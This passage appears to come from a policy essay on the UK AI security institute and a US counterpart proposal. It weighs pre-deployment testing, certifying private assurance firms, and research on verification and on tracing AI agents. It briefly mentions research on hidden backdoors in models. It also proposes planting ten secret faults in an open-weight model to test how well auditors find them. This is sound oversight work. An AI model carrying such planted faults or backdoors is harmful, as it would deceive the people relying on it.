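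A public institute can also examine competing developers on the same terms, negotiate with other governments, and warn ministers about a danger without fear of losing a client. It may not be fully independent of ministers, but it answers to Parliament or Congress rather than to the companies it tests. General capability tests don't require these advantages. IFP acknowledges that industry already does them well, and its plan assigns them few staff. It also thinks people outside government could do much of the research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack. The centre would still repeat some general tests, because a government should not have to take developers' word for their results.

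Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to move beyond pre-deployment testing for similar reasons. They worry that it cannot count on early access and faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. They suggest it help build Britain's assurance industry, with Inspect as the common software. The institute would help define what government buyers need, especially for critical infrastructure that may require a British tester, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms that meet the standard. This would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate.

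Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also have the institute do more research on subjects that few others have developed. These are verification, which includes checking whether a developer or country is keeping a promise about its AI, and how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. The institute would work with ARIA, the British agency for ambitious research, and help set its priorities. They warn against overstretching the technical staff, and specifically against the institute becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services.

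They present the proposal's cut in pre-release testing only as a benefit, because it would free staff. But staff learn what the newest models can do by running those tests. An institute that mostly certified other testers could lose that knowledge, and much of its value to ministers, within a year or two. It makes more sense to hand over routine tests while keeping early access to the few models that seem most dangerous, and to spend the additional £120 million first on tests that rely on secret information.

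The institute should find out how well private firms test models before trusting them with even the routine tests. It could plant ten faults in an open-weight model, give the model to several firms without revealing the faults, and count how many each firm finds. Certification would then depend on finding faults as well as following the right procedure, and the institute could repeat the test with new faults each year.
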